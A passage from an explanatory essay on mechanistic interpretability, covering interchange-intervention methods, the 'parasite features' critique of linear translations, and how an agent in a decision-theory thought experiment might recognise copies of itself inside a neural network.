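*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) describes a method that keeps some of a network's units, builds a smaller network from them, and uses interchange interventions to compare the two. The mapping is fixed beforehand rather than learned, so nobody can build the answers into it. However, the variables are the activations of the kept units, so the method is less suited to finding an algorithm whose variables are spread over many units.

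Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that even linear translations can mislead. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a unit that records the subject's gender but can't affect anything, because it has no outgoing connections. A linear translation can still combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the combined coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can then change "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model chose verbs by gender.

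A complete set of swaps would expose this particular example, because when both sentences are about the same woman, the swap does nothing and the model still says "is". But Sutter and colleagues also report such *parasite features* with linear translations in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

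Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 2024, about swaps that work by activating normally dormant pathways. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such pathways isn't necessarily a fault. The disagreement is partly about aims. A swap that uses a dormant pathway can still help someone control a model, but it doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answers.

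### Searching for an agent in a network

These experiments bear on how an agent should search for its instances, although none of them tests a decision theory. Suppose Armstrong's agent looks for itself in an unfamiliar network and allows translations as flexible as those used on Pythia. If an untrained network would score as well as a working copy, a perfect score should not raise the agent's probability that the network is an instance. A high score from a simple translation fixed in advance would be better evidence.

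Even a genuine match shows only that the network goes through the agent's steps. A swap, like the randomized trials on copies, can't show whether the agent should suppose that the network's output changes with the agent's own output.
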